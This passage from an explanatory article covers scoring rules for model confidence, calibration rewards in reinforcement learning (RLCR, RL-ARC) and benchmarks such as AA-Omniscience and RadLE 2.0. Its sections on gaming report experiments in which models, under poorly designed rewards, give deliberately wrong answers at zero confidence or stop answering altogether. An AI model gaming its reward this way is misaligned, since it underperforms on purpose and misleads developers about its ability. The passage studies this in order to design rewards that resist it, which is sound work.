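|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (states 50% on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (states 90% or 10%, correctly) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C (separates like B, states 99% or 60%) | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| D (states 100%, right on 80%) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

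Model C has a lower Brier score than Model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and C has the worst calibration of the four, because C's resolution more than makes up for its poor calibration. Model D has a lower Brier score than both because it gets more answers right, which lowers its base uncertainty, even though its confidence doesn't help predict which answers are right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, in general, an improvement in the Brier score can't be credited to calibration alone.

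A model's Brier score should be compared with the score it would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every answer. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues trained two separate classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were right. Both had a Brier score of 0.22, with calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.09. The model was right 63% of the time, so stating 63% on every answer would have scored 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, only about 0.01 worse than the classifiers. A simpler predictor that used the model's internal activations scored 0.24, slightly worse than the constant 63%. For a model with 90% accuracy, stating 90% on every answer would score 0.09, so a Brier score of 0.22 would be much worse than the constant.

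### A proper score as an average of threshold tests

Proper scores have a direct connection with the penalties in the previous section. Imagine testing a model under that scoring at every threshold t between 0 and 1, so that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The model states a confidence c once, and software releases its answer in every test where t is below c. If the test at threshold t has weight w(t), the combined score is

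- for a right answer, the integral of w(t) from 0 to c
- for a wrong answer, minus the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) from 0 to c

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), each test with t below c adds 2(1 − t) for a right answer and subtracts 2t for a wrong one. Integrating over t from 0 to c gives a total of 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The total is therefore 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. For example, an answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96 if right and loses 0.64 if wrong.

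The same picture shows why honesty gives the best expected score. An answer with probability p of being right gains points on average in tests with thresholds below p and loses them in tests with thresholds above p. Stating p therefore collects every gain and avoids every loss. A lower figure misses some gains, and a higher one adds some losses. This holds for any positive weights.

The general result goes back to Mark Schervish in 1989. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version for language models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and also credit 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues. They show that slightly raising a stated confidence c must lower the reward for a wrong answer by c/(1 − c) times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. At 90% confidence the ratio is 9, the same as the error penalty that sets a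 90% threshold.

The extra point for a right answer deals with the counterexamples of Kalai and colleagues. The model that is always wrong at 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, but its threshold average is 0, the same as always abstaining, because software would never release its answers. The model that is always right at 0% confidence also scores 0, for the same reason. A model that is always right at 100% confidence scores 1.

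Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. Accuracy is the extreme case, with all the weight on a threshold of zero. A test at a single threshold of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because reported confidences of 51% and 99% both count as answering and earn the same score.

Weighting all thresholds equally gives different scores depending on how each test is scaled. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rescales each test so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Equal weights on that scale give the same Brier-based score as the weight 2(1 − t) above, because the rescaling shrinks the heavy penalties at high thresholds. Without the rescaling, equal weights give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, a score that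 Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. Wu and colleagues also derive a logarithmic score by giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The table uses their scale for the weights and cuts off the logarithmic version at thresholds of 1% and 99% to keep it finite.

| Score | Weight in proportion to | Right at 60% | Wrong at 60% | Wrong at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-based | 1 (all thresholds equal) | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
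| Logarithmic | 1/[t(1 − t)] | 0.89 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0.60 | −0.32 | −3.62 |

The weights also determine whether overconfidence is penalized more than underconfidence. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating either 70% or 90% lowers the Brier-based score by 0.01 points on average, compared with stating 80%. The hybrid score falls by about 0.02 points for 70% and 0.04 for 90%. Stating the true probability gives the best average score under both rules, but a model that can't estimate it exactly has more reason to err on the low side under the hybrid.

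Two proper scores can rank the same models differently. Suppose two models each get 98 of 100 answers right, and one always states 99.99% confidence while the other always states 90%. The first has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.026), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.149 against 0.184). If an answer is released only when the model's confidence meets a threshold, the two models lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 90% and 99.99%, where the first model's answers are released and the second's are withheld. Releasing them is the better choice at thresholds below 98% and the worse choice above it, and the logarithmic score gives thresholds above 98% far more weight than the Brier score does. A hospital might care only about thresholds that high, while someone checking trivia answers has little reason to care about them.

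### When "right" is hard to pin down

The mathematics depends on each answer having a clear outcome. On a four-option question, a model can give every option a probability, and a scoring rule can grade the whole set. Free-text questions have no fixed list of possible answers, and Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score them all, so they ask for one answer and one confidence figure. This lets a model choose which claim to state its confidence in. If the grader accepts both "in autumn" and "on September 10", a calibrated model that gives the season at 95% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.05, while one that gives the date at 60% has 0.24. The less informative answer gets the better score, and the extra point for being right would increase its lead.

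Long answers make this harder because they may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. A confidence figure for each claim would help, but Wu and colleagues point out that correctness is ambiguous even for a single step of reasoning. A step that correctly spots an earlier mistake deserves high confidence as a statement, but it is also a sign that the solution has gone wrong. They therefore ask for confidence only on the steps of the final solution, not on the intermediate reasoning.

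A scoring rule can't grade "probably" until someone turns it into a number, and people disagree about which number it should be. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. If 70 of the 100 answers that a model marks "probably" are right, the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points for a reader who takes the word to mean 60%, and overconfident by 10 for one who takes it to mean 80%.

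In Murphy's formula, only the calibration term uses the stated probability. Resolution depends only on how the answers are grouped and each group's success rate, so it can be measured even when a model expresses confidence in words. Suppose a model marks 50 answers "probably" and gets 40 right, then marks another 50 "possibly" and gets 20 right. The resolution is 0.04, whatever the words mean, and a reader who learned the two success rates could treat the words as probabilities of 80% and 40%. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedging barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This is more worrying than disagreement over what the words mean, because no choice of numbers for the words could fix it.

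Scoring rules compare a model's confidence with the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. According to Wikipedia's article on Humanity's Last Exam, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the benchmark's reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated the result. Suppose a model answers 90% of such questions correctly and states 90% confidence in each answer. Suppose also that 30% of the reference answers are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, and that the model's wrong answers never match them. The grader will then accept only 63% of the model's answers. The model will appear overconfident by 27 percentage points even though its confidence matches its true accuracy, and it could get the best expected Brier score by stating 63% instead.

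Rare grading errors matter most under the logarithmic score. If a grader rejects 2% of right answers, a model that is always right and states 99.9% confidence will have an average penalty of 0.139, while one that states 98% will have 0.098. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, explicitly describes its calibration figures as measuring how well a model's confidence predicts whether the verifier will accept a proof, which is the only outcome the test records.

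## Rewarding calibration in reinforcement learning

A proper scoring rule can grade a single answer, so it can also serve as a training reward. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, a model in training controls its answers as well as its confidence. It can score well by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and accurately reporting no confidence in it. A reward for calibration therefore has to encourage honest confidence reports without also encouraging deliberate errors.

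### How the training works

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The prompt tells the model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. A grader checks the answer against a reference. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

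- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)²
- a wrong answer earns −q²

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to the same question, 32 in this case. It compares each response's reward with the group average, then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. With four invented responses, the comparison looks like this:

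| Response | Correctness-only reward | Relative to average | RLCR reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.80 |
| Right, 40% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.64 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 20% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.01 |

The correctness-only reward treats both errors alike, while RLCR pushes hardest against the confident one.

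### The theorem

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The first part of the theorem concerns calibration. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. The second part concerns correctness. Among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because that reward is p², which rises with p. When q = p, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns nothing.

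However, RLCR gives a model only a weak incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 points, compared with 0.05 under a correctness-only reward.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They kept both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. But their main HotpotQA results come from 1,000 other questions that kept both paragraphs. The table also includes results for 500 held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as the training data, and average results over six unfamiliar datasets.

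| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, evidence complete | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, evidence often missing | Before training | 30.4% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | Correctness-only | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
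| | Correctness-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with little or no loss of accuracy. The accuracy gap of 0.9 percentage points is well within each model's margin of error of about 3 points.

The drop in calibration error makes RLCR look better than it is, because the correctness-only model was a weak baseline. That model had not been trained to state its confidence, and when asked, it nearly always gave a figure close to 100%, so its calibration error of 0.37 is just its error rate. Replacing every figure with 63%, the model's accuracy, would have removed most of the calibration error without any training.

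The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence, since giving the same confidence for every answer can't separate right answers from wrong ones. But on the questions with complete evidence, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, not far below the 0.235 it would have got by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. The gain was larger where evidence was often missing (0.19 against 0.247), perhaps because a model can detect that a paragraph it needs is missing.

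One example question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which the paragraphs don't give. The model answered "Italian" at 80% confidence before training and "American" after correctness-only training. After RLCR it answered "French" at 40%, noting that it was inferring this from his films. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so an exact-match grader would count "French" as wrong.

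The average over the unfamiliar datasets combines very different results:

| Dataset | Accuracy after RLCR | Error before training | Error, correctness-only | Error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
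| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR improved calibration on the four datasets with the lowest accuracy, made no difference on GSM8K, and made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA. It got 91% of the CommonsenseQA answers right, so its calibration error of 0.30 there must come mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it is usually near-certain and the dataset is easy.

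The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to only 0.09. Skipping the analysis also cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

RLCR works better with some starting models than others. On HotpotQA, it reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which used RLCR as a baseline for its own method, also reports a large drop in calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, from 0.43 to 0.07. But the resulting Brier score of 0.25 was no better than that from always stating the average accuracy as the confidence. In another *RL-ARC* experiment, an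 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 52.1% on mathematics benchmarks after RLCR and 59.5% after correctness-only training. Calibration rewards can therefore reduce accuracy in practice, even though the theorem implies that a model doesn't gain reward by sacrificing accuracy.

### How a model can game the reward

The theorem depends on how heavily the Brier score counts. If its weight is k, a model that has probability p of being right and reports confidence p earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 1 this is p², which is never negative. With k = 2 it is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.12 points on average by giving its best answer and reporting 30% confidence, but would lose nothing by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

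Log loss has the same flaw, and no fixed bonus for correctness can fully remove it. The table gives the average reward for an honest best effort under four reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0 under all of them, so a negative figure means that giving up scores higher.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log loss | Brier alone |
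|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The Brier score is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 for a right answer is enough to outweigh it. Without the bonus, a model earns more reward by giving up unless it is certain of its answer. With log loss and the same bonus, it earns more by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 65%. A larger bonus makes this rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because log loss has no upper limit.

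Tan and colleagues give general conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c. This holds for any proper scoring rule.
2. This common ratio is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
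3. At confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition rules out deliberate errors. When a model reports its confidence honestly, the best expected reward rises with the chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). By the second condition, this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it near zero confidence. There, RLCR gives a reward of 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it passes. Doubling the Brier term changes the reward for a right answer to −1 but leaves the reward for a wrong one at 0, so that version fails.

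These conditions are slightly weaker than what a calibration reward needs, because the correctness-only reward also meets them. That reward never rewards a deliberate error, but it doesn't reward reporting confidence honestly. If the ratio is negative at every confidence level, reporting confidence honestly is the only best policy. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting the three conditions is an average of the threshold tests in the previous section, plus fixed amounts that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

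### Does gaming happen in practice?

Damani and colleagues first saw this gaming in an artificial task. They showed the model up to five random draws from five options, and it could either predict the next draw or reply "−1" with 0% confidence. When the reward was correctness minus log loss, the model replied "−1" nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. When the Brier score replaced log loss, it made predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with log loss reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming.

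Tan and colleagues found gaming on ordinary question sets. The table gives accuracy for only one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They made "Reduced HotpotQA" by removing two sources at random. For standard HotpotQA, they report results only for hard questions.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
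| Correctness minus Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score as the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero in every case. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy more selectively on reduced HotpotQA, by a relative 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The reward encourages the model to give up on questions it is likely to get wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this kind of gaming because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

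The incentive doesn't predict exactly where gaming will appear, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open. On hard Big-Math questions the model was right about a third of the time, so doubling the Brier term should have made giving up worthwhile, yet accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath the same reward drove accuracy to zero, even on easy questions that the model trained only for correctness got right 53% of the time. The standard HotpotQA column matches Damani and colleagues' finding that log loss does little harm there, but it doesn't show what happens on data where the model is usually wrong.

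A simple way to make log loss safer is to reduce its weight and set a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 0.188, which removes the incentive to give up at any confidence above 1/203, and a minimum confidence of 1/202. Accuracy then stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone.

### Choosing which way to err

Tan and colleagues arrange the rewards that pass the test from overconfident to underconfident. The correctness-only reward is at the overconfident end, RLCR is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end. Two families of rewards, which they call Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fall between these three. The table applies their formulas to an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

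| Reward | Average loss from stating 90% | Average loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B after training and found that rewards nearer the overconfident end of this order generally produced more overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format. Overconfidence-1000 hardly penalizes errors in either direction, so the overconfidence that remains after training with it may come as much from a weak incentive as from a lopsided one.

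A reward can also pass the test and still reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar under the safe rewards and the correctness-only reward, but with the Brier-log hybrid it fell from 53% to 33% on easy DeepMath questions and from 42% to 29% on hard ones, possibly because the hybrid gives little reward for attempting difficult questions. An answer with a 40% chance of being right that reports 40% confidence earns 0.09 points on average under the hybrid, against 0.16 under RLCR.

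### Rewarding confidence separately from the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to stop the confidence reward from influencing the answer. The Rewarding Doubt method (Stangel et al., 2025) uses a log-loss reward and keeps confidence away from 0% and 100%. Damani and colleagues report that Stangel's team found that applying the reward only to the analysis and confidence, not the answer, could preserve accuracy.

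Damani and colleagues tested this idea with the Brier score, starting from their model trained only for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When it applied only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not how to tell which answers were wrong. The test doesn't directly compare this method with Rewarding Doubt, which uses a different score.

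A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and get the confidence from a separate classifier, which Damani and colleagues built from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, the classifier came close to RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. In mathematics, it was better than RLCR at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, and both had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR did better on unfamiliar datasets, where the HotpotQA classifier had a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58. Running a second model also adds computation to every answer.

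Training a classifier doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) argue that when the correct labels are known, a developer can optimize a proper score directly and reach the same optimum with less noise. Their own model chooses among listed options. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when a model has to write out its reasoning and produce the answer itself, because RLCR can then improve the answer and the confidence together.

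### Rewarding abstention

A developer can reward the model for declining to answer, rather than ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for an abstention. If an abstention earns 0.5, the model learns to judge only whether its chance of being right is above 50%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. It got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, with a calibration error of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61. RLCR did better on both measures of confidence, but the test favours methods that train stated confidence, and it doesn't show whether the first model would have abstained on the right questions if allowed.

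Rewarding abstention can also stop a model from learning. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered about 40% of HotpotQA questions that came with complete evidence, so abstaining would have earned more on average (0.5 points) than answering (0.4). After training that rewarded only correctness, it answered 63% correctly, so answering would have earned more. A model that learns early on to abstain misses the practice that would have raised its accuracy enough for answering to earn more. If all 32 sampled responses abstain, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't reinforce any of them over the others.

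The constant abstention that Che and colleagues reported evidently didn't occur in the HotpotQA experiment, since the model's accuracy rose to 62.1%. RLCR avoids rewarding abstention over trying because "I don't know" at 0% confidence earns 0, while an attempt with any chance of success earns more on average if the model states its confidence honestly.

Questions that have no answer are a separate problem. Tan and colleagues ask whether a model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with almost no confidence and point out what is missing. Either response could be calibrated, but the first is calibrated only if the grader accepts "not enough information" as correct.

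### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, the method of Lee and Lee, asks for two confidence figures, one for the answer (a) and one for the reasoning behind it (r). It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- 0.4(a − r)² if the answer is right
- 0.15r² if the answer is wrong

The penalty on right answers discourages a model from being sure of an answer while doubting the reasoning behind it, and the penalty on wrong answers discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. No grader checks the reasoning during training, so r can only reflect whether the final answer was right.

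The extra terms also slightly shift the confidence figures that maximise expected reward. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, those figures are a = 67% and r = 58%. RL-ARC therefore favours mild underconfidence, although a model still can't increase its expected reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

Lee and Lee trained models on Big-Math problems, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six unfamiliar datasets covering facts and reasoning.

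| Model | Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | With separate confidence model | 56.9% | 0.21 | 47.6% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
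| Qwen3-8B | Correctness-only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | With separate confidence model | 66.6% | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error in every comparison and recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost on Qwen2.5-7B. The improvement over RLCR is modest and depends on the penalty weights. With other weights, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.16 to 0.20, and 0.20 is no better than RLCR's.

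A control experiment by Lee and Lee suggests that most of the improvement over correctness-only training came from lower confidence overall. They shuffled RL-ARC's confidence figures at random among its answers, which removed any connection between a figure and its answer. Calibration error rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on mathematics and from 0.16 to 0.19 on unfamiliar datasets, where the correctness-only model's error was 0.50. Lee and Lee point out that lower confidence can't explain the whole improvement, because the shuffled figures did worse, but by this measure it explains about nine tenths. The AUROC of 0.54 on unfamiliar datasets also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B had learned little about which of its answers there were wrong.

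### From small models to frontier models

All the language models in these training experiments have between about 2 and 8 billion parameters, and researchers trained each on a single kind of question. The incentive calculations, however, apply to models of any size. If a reward gives a higher score to a wrong answer at 0% confidence than to an honest attempt, it does so for a frontier model too, and a more capable model may learn to exploit this faster. Damani and colleagues expect gaming to depend on both model size and the data.

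The size of the benefits is harder to extrapolate. A larger model may have more information about its own errors, which training could use to improve calibration, but it may also start out better calibrated and have less to gain. Grading is also an obstacle, because grading errors could make training unstable. Damani and colleagues therefore used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, but commercial assistants also answer many questions that no program can check reliably.

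Commercial use has begun, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Antunes and colleagues describe Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses among given options and reports probabilities. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the method. The large developers seldom publish calibration figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their training has improved calibration.

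## Benchmarks that penalise confident errors, and what they change

Outsiders can score a model's answers even though they can't see how the company trained it. Several benchmarks now deduct points for wrong answers or ask models how sure they are, but some of these scoring rules still reward bluffing.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, and the total runs from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, launch announcement, 2025). Under this rule, answering improves a model's expected score only when the answer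 is more than 50% likely to be right.

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above zero. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the top score, 54, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

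The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. Suppose a model learns the answers to 30 questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
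|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 33% |
| After | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 22% |

The hallucination rate doubles even though the model makes no more errors than before and its answers are more reliable. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. A more knowledgeable model declines fewer questions, so the same number of errors produces a higher rate.

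A model can therefore lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

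| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 at any error penalty above about 0.54, and lower at any penalty below that. The model with the higher hallucination rate does give more wrong answers here, but the 58-point difference between the rates exaggerates a 17-point difference in wrong answers.

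A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be above about 48%. On an earlier edition of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model but Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate.

The net score has a clear threshold, but the company's main ranking doesn't use it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of its Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy (a) and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate (h). The contribution to the index is therefore 10a + 5(1 − h) points. Comparing the gain and loss from one more answer shows that answering pays only if its chance of being right is above

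1/[2(1 − a) + (1 − h)]

This threshold depends on how the model did on all the other questions. It is 33% for a model that has so far abstained on everything and 58% for one with Gemini 4 Carbon's results. For a model with 75 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 5 abstentions, it is above 100%, so answering lowers the total even when the model is certain to be right. That model's results contribute 8.5 points. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, accuracy adds 0.1 points, but the hallucination rate rises from 80% to 83% and the total drops to 8.43. On the rounded figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 is close to the point where right answers start to lower the total. Using the net score instead would avoid the problem.

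### RadLE 2.0 and equal stakes

Some benchmarks ask for a confidence level as well as an answer. RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models can diagnose radiology images. It has 200 cases, and a model can rate its confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models scored 758.

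Claude Fable 5 led on this confidence-weighted score, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over to a human. The lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

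The penalty evidently changed the ranking, but whether it rewards honest confidence depends on the points at each level. The maximum is 10 points per case. The Decoder reports that a right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number and "I don't know" earns 0. If gains and losses also match at lower levels, a model that stakes s points on an answer with probability p of being right expects to earn

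ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

When p is above one half, the expected score rises with s. A model that assigns 60% probability to its answer has an expected score of 2 points if it stakes 10, but only 1 point if it stakes 5. Its best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and to abstain otherwise, so the scoring rule is not proper. The rule gives the same incentives as AA-Omniscience's net score, so the confidence scale adds nothing.

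Lighter losses at the middle levels would fix this. For example, if a medium-confidence answer earned 6 points when right and lost 2 when wrong, it would have a higher expected score than full confidence whenever p was below two thirds. The Decoder describes only the two ends of the scale, so it's unclear which kind of rule RadLE 2.0 uses.

### The Visibility Benchmark

The Visibility Benchmark (*VB*; Tripathi, 2026) tests whether nine models can tell if something, such as the number on a door, is visible in a photograph. A model answers true or false with a confidence c, or abstains. A correct answer earns c, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.25.

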